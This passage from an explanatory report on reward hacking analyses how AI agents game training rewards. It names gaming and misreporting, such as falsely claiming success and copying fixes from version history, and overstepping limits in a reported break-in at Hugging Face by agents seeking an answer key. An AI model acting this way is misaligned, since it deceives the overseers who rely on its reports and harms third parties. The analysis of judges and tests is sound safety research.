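| Giving a right answer without the requested reasoning | no | a judge of the explanation |
| Claiming success after a failure | no reward to remove | a judge of the closing message |

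The problem in the last row remains even with a perfect verifier, which gives a failed attempt the same score whether the message reports the failure truthfully or falsely. Better tests make a false claim easier to expose, but the reward would favor candor only if it also scored the message.

An agent can do harm on the way to a correct result. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Wong and colleagues write that the agents were after the benchmark's answer key, although METR's investigation suggested that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Answers from a stolen key would pass even a perfect check of the answers, and the break-in would do the same damage whether or not it raised the score.

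Developers could sometimes judge a model's method without a person or another model, by building fixed rules like those in Thaman's benchmark into the reward. But such rules catch only the misconduct that somebody has anticipated. To catch the rest, developers need a judge that can interpret the record, even though such judges miss some exploits and make some false accusations.

Better tests also make that judge's work easier. In the earlier example of a hard task with a 2-point penalty, the judge had to recognize at least 42.5% of exploits to deter cheating. If stronger tests cut the exploits' pass rate from 95% to 30% and honest work still passed 10% of the time, the required detection rate would fall to 10% (0.20 / 2). Stronger tests would not lower the pass rate of a fix copied from the version history, so the judge would still have to recognize 42.5% of those copied fixes unless the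 developer blocked access to the history.
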